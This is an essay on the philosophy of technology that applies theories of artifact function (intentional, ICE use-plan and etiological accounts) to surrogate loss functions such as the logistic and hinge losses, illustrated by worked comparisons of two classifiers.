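# What a training loss is for: theories of artifact function applied to surrogate loss functions

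## What is a surrogate loss, and what would it mean for it to have a function?

A surrogate loss is a quantity that a machine-learning system's training reduces in place of the quantity its designers care about. Suppose an engineer wants a program that rarely mistakes a harmless mole for a melanoma. Her target is the number of mistakes, but she would typically have the computer minimize a surrogate, a different number that is much easier to work with and usually falls when mistakes fall.

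Philosophers of biology and technology have long argued about what makes it true that a heart is for pumping blood, or that an umbrella is for keeping off rain. They call such a purpose the thing's function. The "function" in "loss function" is a separate, mathematical term for a rule that turns inputs into an output. But people also make surrogate losses and use them for a purpose, so we can ask what a surrogate is for and what would count as its failing, as we can with an umbrella.

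### How training works

In machine learning, a model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. The simplest kind of spam filter, a linear classifier, represents each email as a list of features $x$, such as how often the word "prize" occurs. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to a constant, giving the score $z = w \cdot x + b$. If $z$ is above zero, it labels the email as spam. The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are the parameters. A large neural network has billions of parameters and a much more complicated formula, but training it is also a search for good parameter values.

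The loss measures how bad the present values are, which the search needs to know in order to improve them. Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What is a Loss Function?* defines a loss as a single number that increases as the model performs worse. The glossary treats "cost function" and "objective function" as synonyms for "loss function", while the computer scientist Grosse, in the lecture notes *Training a Classifier*, uses "loss" for one example and "cost" for the average over all examples.

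Most training works by gradient descent. For each parameter, the computer calculates how fast the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. The list of these rates is called the gradient. The computer then shifts all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and repeats the process many times. A training run is one execution of this procedure with a particular model, data, loss and rule for updating the parameters.

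*The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) describes what training optimizes as a proxy for what we want the system to do. LaCroix's example is a program that labels images. Its designers want correct labels on new images, but they have only a loss on old ones. They have substituted old images for new ones and a loss for the number of wrong labels. The first substitution raises the problem of generalization, which has a large theory of its own. The second is what makes a loss a surrogate, and it would remain even if the engineers had unlimited data.

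### Why not train on the error rate?

The obvious loss for a classifier is the 0-1 loss, which assigns 0 to a right answer and 1 to a wrong one, so its average is the error rate. But in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, a doctoral thesis on how surrogate losses relate to target losses, Zhong (2025) observes that most learning algorithms optimize a loss other than the target. Typically the target is too hard to minimize computationally or lacks the smoothness that optimization methods need, and the 0-1 loss has both problems.

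The 0-1 loss is not smooth. Suppose a spam email has a score of −0.8, so the classifier wrongly lets it through. If a small change to one weight moves the score to −0.7999, the email still gets through and the loss is still 1. The rate of change is therefore zero for every parameter, unless a score sits exactly on the boundary, where the loss jumps and has no rate of change. "Gradient descent will go nowhere," as Grosse puts it. He adds that reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and reward, can minimize the 0-1 loss directly, though far less efficiently.

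Finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is NP-hard, even for an algorithm that ignores slopes and searches for the best parameters directly. An efficient general method for an NP-hard problem would give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. This class, called NP, includes many scheduling, routing and logic problems for which nobody has found an efficient method. Finding an approximate answer can also be NP-hard. Earlier work showed this for guaranteeing 261/262 of the best possible number of right answers, and later results lowered that fraction to 84/85 and then to barely more than a half. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) proved a stronger result. Even when a very simple rule, such as "contains 'prize' and lacks a greeting", fits 99% of the examples, it is NP-hard to find a linear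 classifier that gets 51% of them right, although always giving the more common answer gets at least 50% right.

This result concerns the worst case. When some linear classifier gets every example right, finding one is easy, and the theorem doesn't show that the data sets people actually train on are hard. It also assumes that P ≠ NP, meaning that no efficient method exists for the hardest problems in NP. *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) notes that this question is still open. Computer scientists often made a stronger assumption, that 3-SAT, the standard hard logic problem, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with its size. OpenAI refuted this in October 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) describes the new algorithm, which takes a number of steps that grows more slowly than any exponential, but still far too fast to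 count as efficient. So "NP-hard" no longer suggests "needs exponential time", but the case for surrogates is roughly unchanged.

Engineers therefore replace the error rate with, in Grosse's words, "another one we trust less but which is easier to optimize". Many practical algorithms use a convex, or bowl-shaped, surrogate so that gradient descent cannot get stuck in a dip partway down, at least when the classifier is linear. The lower trust is fair, because the resulting classifiers do not necessarily make the fewest errors, as *Learning Halfspaces and Neural Networks with Random Initialization* (2015) points out.

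How does anyone pick a surrogate? Grosse's notes go through three attempts, and the reasons for rejecting the early ones are instructive.

He starts with squared error, half the squared distance between the score and the right label, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". On a "yes" example, a wrong score of 0 gives a loss of 1/2, while a score of 9, which is confidently right, gives a loss of 32. To fix this, he squashes the score into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and keeps the squared error. Now a "yes" example with a score of −5 gets an output of about 0.0067, which is almost as wrong as possible, but the slope of the loss there has a size of only about 0.0066, so the worst mistakes hardly change the parameters.

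Grosse's last attempt is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. The slope at the same point is then 0.993, about 150 times steeper. He says explicitly that this change has little to do with the target. If you care only about classification errors, outputs of 0.01 and 0.00001 on a "yes" example are equally wrong. Squared error works poorly because it barely changes between those two outputs, and so gives gradient descent almost no sign that the model is "getting warmer".

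### Two models, two rankings

Cross-entropy combined with the logistic function is usually called the logistic loss. It is simplest to write in terms of the margin $m$, which is the score when the right answer is "yes" and the score with its sign flipped when the right answer is "no". The margin is positive when the model is right, negative when it is wrong, and large when the model is confident. Zhong gives the loss as

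$$\log_2(1+e^{-m}).$$

The loss is 1 at a margin of 0, 0.026 at a margin of 4, and 5.8 at a margin of −4. We can now compare two models on the same four cases.

| Model | Margins | Loss on each case | Mean loss | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.930, 0.930, 0.930, 0.930 | 0.930 | 0% |
| B | 4, 4, 4, −0.5 | 0.026, 0.026, 0.026, 1.405 | 0.371 | 25% |

B does much better than A on the surrogate, but A does better on the target because it makes no mistakes and B makes one. A does poorly on the surrogate because its answers are only barely right, and the logistic loss is nearly as high for a barely right answer as for a score of exactly zero.

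The comparison holds only for the two models with their current scores. Multiplying all of A's scores by 13 changes none of its answers, but it raises the margins to 1.3 and lowers the mean loss to 0.348, which is below B's. (Doubling B's scores raises its mean loss to 0.474, because its mistake grows too.) Gradient descent starting from A could lower the loss in this way without passing through any model like B. So the example shows that the surrogate and the target can rank two given models differently, but it isn't evidence that training on the logistic loss ends in a bad model.

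Theorists mostly ask instead where training would end if it went perfectly. They call a surrogate consistent with a target if minimizing the average surrogate loss also minimizes the target. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) describes the procedure for classification: one minimizes the surrogate, turns scores into answers by cutting at zero, and must then prove that the result also minimizes classification error. A convex loss is consistent exactly when it has a slope at margin zero and that slope is negative. The logistic loss is consistent because its slope there is about −0.72.

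A bound that Zhong quotes shows why consistency and the A/B example do not conflict. If training may choose any classifier, the error rate exceeds its minimum by at most $\sqrt{2d}$, where $d$ is the amount by which the mean logistic loss exceeds its own minimum. If the four cases are the whole population, both minimums are zero, and the bound limits B's error rate to 86%. For A the limit is 136%, which rules nothing out. The bound becomes useful only when the loss is close to its minimum.

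A surrogate can track its target in some respects and not in others. The logistic loss and the error rate can rank two models differently, but the model that minimizes the logistic loss also minimizes the error rate, provided training can choose from all classifiers. In practice, training chooses from a restricted set, such as linear classifiers, and much of Zhong's thesis reworks the guarantees for that case. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) also starts from a target loss and a surrogate loss and examines how far the error on one limits the error on the other.

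### Three things people call "the loss"

An engineer might remark on Monday that the loss is convex, on Tuesday that the loss has a bug, and on Wednesday that the loss was a poor choice for this project. She is talking about a formula, then a piece of code, then the use of that code in one training run. (People also call the number that comes out, such as 0.371, "the loss", but that is a reading, like a temperature.)

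The formula is $\log_2(1+e^{-m})$. It has no location and cannot wear out. Grosse writes it with natural logarithms, which multiplies every value by the same constant and so preserves all rankings. Whether that makes it a different formula matters little. Zhong credits the logistic loss to work by Pierre-François Verhulst in 1838 and Joseph Berkson in 1944, well before machine learning researchers adopted it.

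Code for a loss can fail even when the formula is correct. If a model is confident and mistaken, the probability it gives to the right answer may be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the program then tries to take the logarithm of zero. At a margin of −1,000, for example, the formula has a finite value, but a naive transcription of it returns infinity. Grosse avoids this by merging two steps into one and calling a library routine, `np.logaddexp`. He also warns that training can often seem to go well even when the code that computes the gradient is totally wrong.

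The use is this code applied in this run, to these data, to serve this target. Only the use involves a target. A weather service that wants accurate probabilities of rain can run the same file, and there the logistic loss is not a surrogate for an error rate. Someone who inspected the formula and the file as closely as possible could not tell which target they served.

Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* describes artifacts as objects that intentional agents produce, use or design. Its examples are objects like hammers and umbrellas, so counting surrogate losses as artifacts is an extension of the description, but a reasonable one. The description best fits a loss in the form of code, which programmers write and other programmers copy. Artiga notes that copying an artifact often means copying its form and not its material, and that an outside agent has to do the copying.

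The formula is harder to classify as an artifact, because anyone who thinks mathematicians discover formulas will deny that Verhulst or Berkson made anything. But Artiga also discusses seashell horns, which people use as instruments although nobody made them. A formula chosen to train a classifier could count as an artifact on the same terms. A use is an event rather than an object, so it is an artifact only in a derivative sense. The artifact is the code as set up for that run, just as the artifact in a carpenter's use of a hammer is the hammer.

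### What a theory of function has to explain

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function and the noise is a side effect, even though the heart does both just as reliably. Philosophers use "proper function" for what a thing is supposed to do, as opposed to what it happens to do.

Training on the logistic loss also has several regular effects. It usually reduces errors, it uses electricity, and it increases scores even after every answer is right, as the scaling of model A illustrates. Using electricity is clearly not a function of the loss. The growing scores are harder to classify, because they may suit an engineer who wants confident answers but not one who wants accurate probabilities. Even a complete list of effects does not separate functions from side effects, which is the first thing Artiga requires a theory of artifact function to do.

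He also asks that the theory allow for malfunction. A computer fan that no longer cools is a broken fan, because cooling is what it is supposed to do. Applied to losses, this test has real consequences. If the logistic loss is supposed to rank models as the error rate does, its verdict on A and B is a failure. If it is supposed to supply usable gradients, nothing went wrong. (How many ways a loss can malfunction is a question of its own.)

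A function should also help explain why the thing exists and has the structure it has. Fans have blades because they are for moving air. Similarly, the logistic loss slopes everywhere, even where the error rate is flat, and a good account of its function should explain why.

The remaining two tests apply only to artifacts. One is that the first example of a new kind can already have a function. Gideon Sundback's first zipper was for fastening clothes before there was a second one. New kinds of loss are introduced constantly. Zhong's thesis, for example, introduces a family of losses for classifiers that have to withstand deliberate tampering with their inputs, and it would be odd to say that these losses had no function until other people adopted them.

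The other test concerns what the philosopher Beth Preston calls phantom functions, which people ascribe to a kind of thing that has never been able to perform them. The nazar, an eye-shaped amulet, is for warding off the evil eye, but no nazar has ever done so because the evil eye does not exist. In 2013 newspapers reported on a man who said he had built a time machine. They doubted that it worked but did not question what it was for. Preston's own example is the bug zapper, which is supposed to reduce the number of mosquitoes nearby, though some evidence suggests it may increase it.

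Some philosophers do not accept phantom functions. Preston finds them appealing but does not require a theory to account for them, because she thinks no theory can meet every requirement at once. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas want some evidence that an object could do a job before anyone credits it with that function, which rules out saying that a tea bag is for flying to the moon. Artiga replies that when scientists object that a homeopathic remedy does not cure anything, they assume that curing is its function.

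The nearest candidate in the technical literature for a loss with a phantom function again concerns tampering. Zhong proves, under mild assumptions, that the convex surrogates commonly used to train tamper-resistant classifiers admit no useful bound of the kind described above, so a low surrogate loss does not guarantee a low error rate under tampering. To say that such a loss is for guaranteeing resistance would be to ascribe to it a function it cannot perform. But the lack of a guarantee does not mean that the loss cannot help. Models trained on these losses may still be fairly resistant, so the losses are more like the bug zapper than the amulet.

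Artiga also prefers a theory that draws no hard line between artifacts and organisms, and one that gives "function" a single sense for all artifacts, though he ranks the single sense below the other requirements. He then proposes a theory that combines intentions with copying, in response to three older theories that differ over where functions come from.

- The intentional theory holds that an artifact's function is what its designers, makers or users intend it to do.
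- The etiological theory (from the Greek for "cause") holds that a thing's function is the past effect that explains why things of its kind were selected or copied.
- The system theory holds that a thing's function is what it contributes to a capacity of some larger system, as the heart contributes pumping to circulation.

Philosophers developed these theories using examples such as hearts, hammers and amulets. Nobody seems to have applied them systematically to loss functions, so claims about what a theory implies for a loss are usually inferences from the theory rather than statements by its defenders.

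Two questions motivate applying theories of function to surrogate losses. The first is whether a surrogate's proper function is to track the target, or whether good surrogates merely happen to track it while serving another function, such as giving gradient descent a slope to follow. The second is how to judge a training run when the surrogate is faulty. Suppose a team unknowingly trains on a loss that rewards the wrong thing, and the run successfully lowers that loss. One could argue that the run fulfilled its function, since the team set it up to lower that loss, or that it failed, since its function was to serve the target.

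## Does the designer's intention give a loss its function?

The most obvious answer to "what is this loss for?" is whatever the people who chose it meant it to do. An engineer trains her spam filter on the logistic loss because she wants fewer mistakes, so the function of that loss is to reduce mistakes. Artiga finds this simple intentional theory in the work of Karen Neander, John Searle and Lynne Rudder Baker. (Neander holds this only about artifacts. For organs she defends an etiological theory.)

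Kroes (2010), in *Theories of Technical Functions*, quotes Searle's view that an object is a screwdriver only because people use it as one, made it to be one or regard it as one. Searle also thinks it is an objective fact that the object is a screwdriver. People's attitudes create that fact, but others can still be wrong about it. On this view, if a team set up the logistic loss to reduce a filter's mistakes, an outsider who thinks it is there to estimate probabilities is mistaken.

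*Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority* (Koslicki 2023) explains that Amie Thomasson gives special authority to whoever makes the first artifact of a new kind. The maker needs a substantive concept of what she is making, and that concept sets the conditions for success. She may fail to meet those conditions, or fail to notice that she hasn't met them, but she can't be wrong about what they are, just as parents can't be wrong about the name they give their child. On this view, Zhong's new losses for tamper-resistant classifiers might not help, but Zhong couldn't be wrong about what they were meant to do.

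The simple theory assigns functions too easily. Suppose an engineer replaces her loss with the constant 7 and sincerely intends this to reduce mistakes. The slope is zero everywhere, so gradient descent never changes a parameter. On the simple theory, she has still made a loss whose function is to reduce mistakes, though a very bad one. *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations* (de Ridder 2006) describes a parallel case, a mad designer who sets out to build a spacecraft from matchsticks, and Koslicki describes someone who declares that a pen is now a thermometer. It seems more natural to say that these people made no spacecraft and no thermometer than that they made defective ones.

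An intentional theory of function must require more than a wish that the artifact work, but it can't require success. Kroes points out that a television with a broken switch is still a television, although nobody can watch it. Success also isn't enough, because using a coin to turn a screw doesn't make it a screwdriver.

### Use plans and justified beliefs

Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas propose justified belief as that condition. They call their account the ICE theory because, as Houkes and Vermaas (2010), in *The ICE-function theory*, explain, it takes elements from intentional, causal-role and evolutionist theories. (The last two correspond roughly to the system and etiological theories.)

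Its basic notion is a use plan, a series of considered actions that someone takes to reach a goal by manipulating some object. Putting water in the pot, filling a filter with grounds and so on to make coffee is a use plan for both the percolator and the grounds. An engineer training a spam filter also follows a plan. She collects labelled emails, uses gradient descent to lower the logistic loss, labels as spam any email that scores above zero, and counts the mistakes on fresh emails. The logistic loss is one of the things she uses in this plan.

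According to Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, a person is justified in ascribing a capacity to an object as its function, relative to a use plan, if and only if she meets these conditions:

- She believes that the object has the capacity.
- She believes that the plan reaches its goal partly because of that capacity.
- She can justify both beliefs.
- Either she communicated the plan and her beliefs to other people, or she received the plan along with testimony that its designer held those beliefs.

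De Ridder quotes an earlier version of the last condition that also requires the plan's designers to have deliberately selected the object for this capacity.

The constant loss doesn't have the function of reducing mistakes because nobody could justify believing that it reduces them. Using electricity isn't a function of a loss either. The engineer can justifiably believe that computing the loss uses electricity, but no designer selected the loss for that, and the electricity use doesn't explain why her plan works. Houkes and Vermaas similarly exclude a car's noise and pollution from its functions.

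ICE is a theory of when a person may ascribe a function to an object, which is not quite the same as a theory of what gives the object its function. Kroes illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If Hansson tells a friend that an object in his violin case is a shoulder rest, he ascribes a function and may be wrong. If he decides to start using a cushion as a shoulder rest, he assigns a function, and the attempt may fail but can't be false. Kroes argues that beliefs about what an object can do don't make its function depend on anyone's mind. If anything in ICE makes function mind-dependent, it is the designers' act of selecting the object, which for a surrogate loss is the choice to train on it.

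### From percolators to code

Houkes and Vermaas's definition of function is written for material objects and covers only "physicochemical" capacities. They leave others to decide whether it extends to things like the First Amendment. A formula has no physicochemical capacities, and a program has them only when a machine runs it.

The account seems adaptable to software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* observes that programmers build in layers, and that one abstract thing often realizes another. For example, a programmer may use an array to build a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first to come out, and both are abstract. So the structure that explains an artifact's capacity need not be physical. For a loss, we can replace "physicochemical capacity" with whatever the code can do because of what it computes.

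Testing a percolator involves making coffee, but part of the justification for a loss can be a proof, such as the bound that Zhong quotes for the logistic loss. The proof applies to the formula and does not rule out bugs in the code that implements it.

It also introduces a standard of correctness separate from the use plan. According to the encyclopedia, a mathematical definition becomes a specification when someone decides that it is to govern a program. *Computational Intention* distinguishes this decision from the conditions of correctness, which require the program's inputs and outputs to agree with the definition. Code that returns infinity for the logistic loss at a margin of −1,000 violates its specification, while code that computes the formula correctly meets it, even if training on the formula produces a useless spam filter. The filter fails only by the standard of the use plan,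 whose goal is few mistakes.

The encyclopedia raises another worry about crude intentional theories: a state of mind seems unable to constrain what a device should do. It suggests looking at practice instead. People show that they take a definition as the standard by checking the device against it and treating mismatches as errors. We can also apply this test to a target by looking at what people measure after training.

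### What Cortes and Vapnik wanted

Most engineers never write down why they use a particular loss, but Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik did in *Support-Vector Networks* (1995). They extended an earlier method for finding the boundary with the widest gap between two classes of training examples, which worked only if some boundary separated the classes perfectly. When none does, they write, one may want to separate the examples "with a minimal number of errors".

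To express this aim, they give each example a slack $\xi_i$, which is at least zero, and require its margin to be at least $1-\xi_i$. An example with a margin of 1 or more needs no slack, while one with a margin of −0.5 needs a slack of 1.5. They then consider minimizing

$$\sum_i \xi_i^{\sigma}$$

for a very small exponent $\sigma$. Any positive number raised to a power near zero is close to 1, so this sum is nearly a count of the examples that need slack.

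The obstacle is again that minimizing the number of errors is, in general, as hard as any problem in NP. To avoid this, Cortes and Vapnik set $\sigma$ to 1, so that the sum adds up the slacks instead of counting them, and an efficient method exists. This substitute is now known as the hinge loss. The full quantity they minimize also has a term that favours a wide gap, and a constant $C$ sets the balance. (In their experiments they squared the sum of slacks, which doesn't change which of two sums is larger.)

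They note that 1 is the smallest exponent for which the problem has a unique solution. This suggests that they wanted to stay as close to counting as they could, although they don't say so. If they had cared only about ease of computation, they would have had no reason to start from a count.

It is less clear what they were counting as errors, because a note defines a training error as an example with any positive slack, but in the experimental section a training example is misclassified if its slack is above 1. An example with a margin of 0.1 has a slack of 0.9, so it is an error by the note's definition even though the model classifies it correctly. The difference matters for models A and B from the previous section.

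| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Slacks | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0, 0, 1.5 |
| Sum of slacks | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Examples with any slack | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 1 |

B does better than A on both the substitute and the count it replaced. A's only advantage is that it gives fewer wrong answers.

The lowest achievable number of examples with slack equals the lowest achievable number of wrong answers, provided the weights can grow freely. Multiplying A's scores by 10 raises every margin to 1 and removes all the slack, and scaling up the scores also works for any set of examples that a boundary classifies correctly. A large $C$ reduces the relative penalty on the large weights this requires. Still, even a careful published statement of intent leaves open whether the aim was few examples with slack or few wrong answers, and A and B rank in opposite orders under the two readings.

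Cortes and Vapnik's results settle the question, because they measured how often their boundaries gave wrong answers. On handwritten digits from US mail, their straight-line boundaries misclassified 12.0% of the test images and their curved ones between 4.2% and 4.7%, compared with 5.1% for a specialized neural network and 2.5% for people. In small demonstrations with points on a plane, they also report that no other boundary of the same type makes fewer errors, which compares the substitute directly with the target.

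They meet the ICE conditions fairly easily. They selected the sum of slacks, published the plan for using it, and believed that it would yield accurate classifiers. They justified this belief with an efficient algorithm, good test results and a guarantee that, if some boundary makes no errors and $C$ is large enough, their method finds the error-free boundary with the widest gap. They offered no proof that minimizing the sum also minimizes the number of errors when every boundary makes some. ICE doesn't require such a proof, so they could justifiably say that the function of the sum of slacks was to lead training to a classifier with few errors.

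### Whose intention counts?

Cortes and Vapnik invented their method and used it themselves. More often, the inventor and the user are different people. Verhulst, whose work led to the logistic loss, was modelling population growth. Much later, someone else wrote a library routine for the loss, and an engineer today may use that routine only because it is the default.

Koslicki describes two cases in which the originator's intention seems to be the wrong guide to an artifact's function. In the first, which she develops from a suggestion by Hilary Kornblith, the maker of the first carabiner meant it as emergency brass knuckles, but everyone since has used carabiners to connect safety equipment. In the second, which she takes from Massimiliano Carrara and Vermaas, Alexander Graham Bell intended the telephone as an aid for people with impaired hearing, and later users made it a device for talking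 at a distance. Carrara and Vermaas suggest that this case is historically accurate. If the originator's intention determined function, telephones would be hearing aids, and by the same reasoning the logistic loss would have a function related to population growth.

Koslicki considers four replies for those who think the originator's intention determines an artifact's function. One is to describe Bell's intention more generally, as the wish to turn sound into electronic signals, but this misrepresents what he wanted. Similarly, Verhulst may have wanted a curve that rises and levels off, but it doesn't follow that he wanted to train anything.

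One could instead say that the telephone has both the function Bell intended and the function its users gave it. Koslicki objects that hearing aids and telephones would then belong to the same kind. This objection is weaker for formulas, since it isn't a problem for one formula to have uses in both demography and spam filtering. But even with a list of all the formula's functions, we still wouldn't know which one to judge a particular training run by.

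A third reply is that either the originator or the users can determine the function, but this doesn't settle what the function is when they disagree. They could easily disagree about a loss, since a library's author may want accurate probabilities while an engineer who uses the library wants few mistakes.

The reply Koslicki takes most seriously is that the later users created a new artifact. Simon Evnine, who has developed this idea, calls the process counter-use, in which people deliberately use a thing against its existing norms until a new practice takes hold. When a community reclaims a slur, for example, it creates a new word with the old spelling. Similarly, one could say statisticians and machine-learning researchers created the logistic loss out of a population curve. This explains the case of Verhulst's curve well, but not the case of the engineer who accepts a default loss, because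 she isn't trying to change any norms and may not know which loss she is using.

ICE ascribes functions relative to a use plan, so it doesn't have to choose among competing answers. Houkes and Vermaas's example is aspirin, which is a painkiller in one plan and a blood thinner in another, even if the tablets are identical. Similarly, the logistic loss can be for producing accurate probabilities in a weather service's plan and for making few mistakes in a spam filter's. The last ICE condition also covers an engineer who accepts a default, because she received the plan and can rely on its designer's beliefs. De Ridder compares this to reading the label on a box. When his car won't start, he is entitled to say that it ought to because competent engineers designed it to start, even if he doesn't know how the engine works.

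A default loss can still suit the library author's plan better than the engineer's. Suppose the engineer is building the mole classifier, and missing a melanoma is far worse than raising a false alarm. The default logistic loss treats the two mistakes alike. Houkes and Vermaas distinguish proper use, which follows a plan that acknowledged designers have established, from rational use, which follows a plan that makes sense for reaching the goal. The engineer is using the loss properly but not very rationally. The library's author could not have prevented this, because an author can document a plan for training classifiers in general but can't specify how serious each mistake will be for a given user.

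Artiga requires the person whose intention confers a function to have some control over the object, so merely thinking of the Eiffel Tower as a bird's nest doesn't give it that function. Deliberately leaving something alone can count as control, so an engineer who knows she could change the default loss and keeps it has her own intention about it. If she doesn't know the setting exists, she has no such intention, and any function the loss has in her project comes from the library author's plan.

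### Lowering the loss, classifying well, helping patients

An engineer at a hospital might truthfully say that she is trying to lower the loss, classify moles correctly and help patients. The simple theory seems to make each of these a function of the loss. Houkes and Vermaas raise the same difficulty for mobile phones. A company may produce phones to increase its market share, but that doesn't make a phone a "market-share-enlarger", in the same category as a car that another company made for the same reason.

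Their solution is to look at the plan in which someone actually uses the object. A scheme from the engineering literature, reproduced in STRUCTURE magazine (2014), distinguishes what a person wants to accomplish (the goal), what she does to accomplish it (actions), the artifact's role in those actions (function), what the artifact does to fill that role (behaviour) and how it is built (structure). For the hospital's loss, the goal is a classifier that makes few mistakes, and the action is to train it by lowering the loss. The function is the loss's role in that training. The loss's behaviour is to return a number, with a slope, for any setting of the parameters, and its structure is the formula and the code.

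Helping patients is the goal of a different plan, in which a doctor photographs a mole, runs the classifier and decides whether to refer the patient. The doctor uses the classifier but not the loss. The training program lowers the loss, so it is odd to call that a function of the loss. The magazine adds that engineers also use the word "function" for goals and for behaviour. That may be why one engineer says the loss is for classifying well and another says it is for providing gradients, without either noticing a disagreement.

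One could object that the two plans need not be separated. Houkes and Vermaas suggest telling plans apart by their goals, or by their actions and the order of those actions, but they admit that these criteria are incomplete. Someone could describe the training and the clinic as one long plan for helping patients. Under ICE, helping patients still would not be the function of the loss, because a function is a capacity that contributes to a goal, not the goal itself. But treating the two as one plan would change which capacities contribute. If missed melanomas do most of the harm, the error rate is itself only a stand-in for what the hospital cares about, and a loss could follow the error rate closely while doing little for patients.

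### Effects nobody intended

Artiga's main objection to intentional theories is that some artifacts seem to have functions that nobody intended. A totem pole may strengthen a tribe's sense of identity without any member intending or noticing this. Sociologists call such effects latent functions, and much of anthropologists' work is finding them. Post-it notes are a milder case because, although their inventor, Spencer Silver, was trying to make a super-strong adhesive, later users did intend the notes for their present purpose.

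Training with the logistic loss keeps raising scores even after every answer is right. Suppose this protects spam filters against small changes in wording, but nobody has noticed. On an intentional theory, the protection would be a lucky side effect. It could become a function once someone noticed it and circulated a plan that relied on it, as happened when doctors began to prescribe aspirin to prevent blood clots.

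That seems reasonable for a single project, but less satisfying for a loss that thousands of projects have copied. If engineers kept the logistic loss because their filters kept working well, and never knew why, the protection would explain why the loss is in use today, even though nobody planned it. Someone who thinks functions should explain why things exist has a reason to count the protection as a function.

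### What the theory implies for models A and B

On the simple theory, the team's intention determines whether the logistic loss failed when it ranked B above A. It failed if they wanted it to rank every pair of models the way the error rate does. If they only wanted training to produce a classifier that makes few mistakes, the comparison doesn't show a failure.

ICE is more restrictive. Anyone who has worked through the example knows that the logistic loss can't rank all models correctly, so she can't justifiably ascribe that function to it. De Ridder raises a similar problem about malfunction. The owner of a broken phone no longer believes that it can carry her voice, so ICE would stop her from ascribing that function to it. His remedy is to let her believe instead that the phone should have the capacity, given what its designers communicated. This remedy would help with the logistic loss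 only if its designers had promised a correct ranking, and Grosse, for one, says that we trust the surrogate loss less than the error rate.

A beginner who has read only Stanford HAI's glossary, which defines a loss as a number that increases as the model performs worse, has something close to testimony that losses rank models correctly. She might then be justified in ascribing that function to them, and she would see the verdict on A and B as a failure while an expert would not. It is uncomfortable for the function to depend on who is ascribing it. Koslicki goes further and argues that inventors and users can all be wrong, as they are about amulets, which might be better classified as jewelry. The justification condition in ICE removes many such errors but not all, since a justified belief can be false.

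The expert can point to the bound that Zhong quotes, which shows that the logistic loss tracks the error rate near the minimum and under ideal conditions. Her plan works partly because of this capacity, so under ICE she can call it a function. But her plan also works because the loss has a slope for gradient descent to follow, and designers select losses for that too. Both capacities can be functions, because De Ridder allows a use plan to single out a few. ICE therefore supports calling tracking *a* function of a surrogate, but not *the* function.

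The intentional approach explains why nobody can tell from the formula and the file which target a loss serves. *The physical connection* (2006) concludes that engineers can ascribe functions to an artifact's components from physical structure alone, but must consider users' goals and actions to ascribe one to the whole artifact. Applied to software, this suggests that a programmer who examined a training program could work out that the loss supplies the slope, but not what the loss is supposed to track. A spam filter's loss is connected to the error rate because someone chose that loss to reduce mistakes.

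## Does a history of selection and copying give a loss its function?

Defenders of etiological theories look for a loss's function in the reasons it became widely used, rather than in what anyone intended it to do. If the logistic loss spread partly because it made spam filters resistant to small changes in wording, that resistance may be part of what the loss is for, even if nobody noticed it.

### Wright's formula and the gas leak

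The philosopher Larry Wright put the idea into a formula in 1973. The function of X is to do Z if and only if

- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they thump, so only pumping passes the test. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, points out that a system theorist mentions pumping to explain how circulation works, while an etiological theorist mentions it to explain why there are hearts. For a loss, the etiological theorist has to explain why a certain line is in a training script.

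In 1976 Christopher Boorse showed that Wright's formula counts some effects as functions when they aren't. In his example, gas escapes from a break in a laboratory hose and knocks out the scientist before he can mend it. The break is still there because it releases gas, and the release is a consequence of the break, so by the formula the break is for releasing gas. A mistake in a team's loss code could similarly stop the program from printing the warning that would reveal it. The mistake would still be there because it suppresses the warning, but suppressing the warning would hardly be its function.

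According to Ruth Millikan's account, as quoted in Eaton's *Artifacts and Their Functions* (2020), an item has a function when it was copied from earlier items with similar traits, those traits helped to produce the copies, and selection at some point favoured the traits for that contribution. The broken hose has lasted, but it has no such ancestors. Philosophers call accounts like this selected-effects theories.

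Because an item's function depends on its history of selection and copying, an item can have a function that it never performs. Capraru repeats Millikan's example of sperm, whose function is to fertilize eggs although most never do. Similarly, if past success at training classifiers explains why people copy a loss, one run that produces a useless classifier does not change the loss's function.

If other teams copy the script, they copy the team's mistake with it. The mistake survives each round of copying because it suppresses the warnings that would reveal it, so it seems to have a function after all under Millikan's condition. Capraru's own theory would probably exclude it, because he requires the effect to contribute to some state that the thing's makers tend to reach despite disturbances, as a homing pigeon gets home from many starting points. Suppressed warnings do not help engineers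 reach such a state.

Bourgeois (2014), in *Purpose and Design in Organisms and Artifacts*, calls the etiological approach to function the most widely accepted but thinks it ties function too closely to origin. Artifacts are a good test of that objection because people often use them in ways that have little to do with how they originated.

### Forks, paper clips and phonographs

Beth Preston applied the etiological idea to technology. On her account, an artifact's proper function is what earlier things of its kind did successfully that explains why people keep reproducing them. Eaton compares this to breeding animals. According to Eaton, breeders gave basset hounds long ears because such ears trap scent. Few Americans now hunt with bassets, but breeders still select for long ears because people find them cute, so the same ears now have a different function.

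On this account, an artifact's function can differ from how people usually use it. Eaton cites a survey in which only one paper clip in ten ever held papers together. Holding papers is still their function, because that is why people make more of them.

Eaton also argues that makers' intentions cannot give an artifact its function. Depositing a goal in an inanimate object, she writes, would take "magic or something like it". This argument seems weak, because a fork's selection history isn't inside the fork either. A defender of intentions can say that function is a relation to a person's plan, just as Eaton says it is a relation to a selection history.

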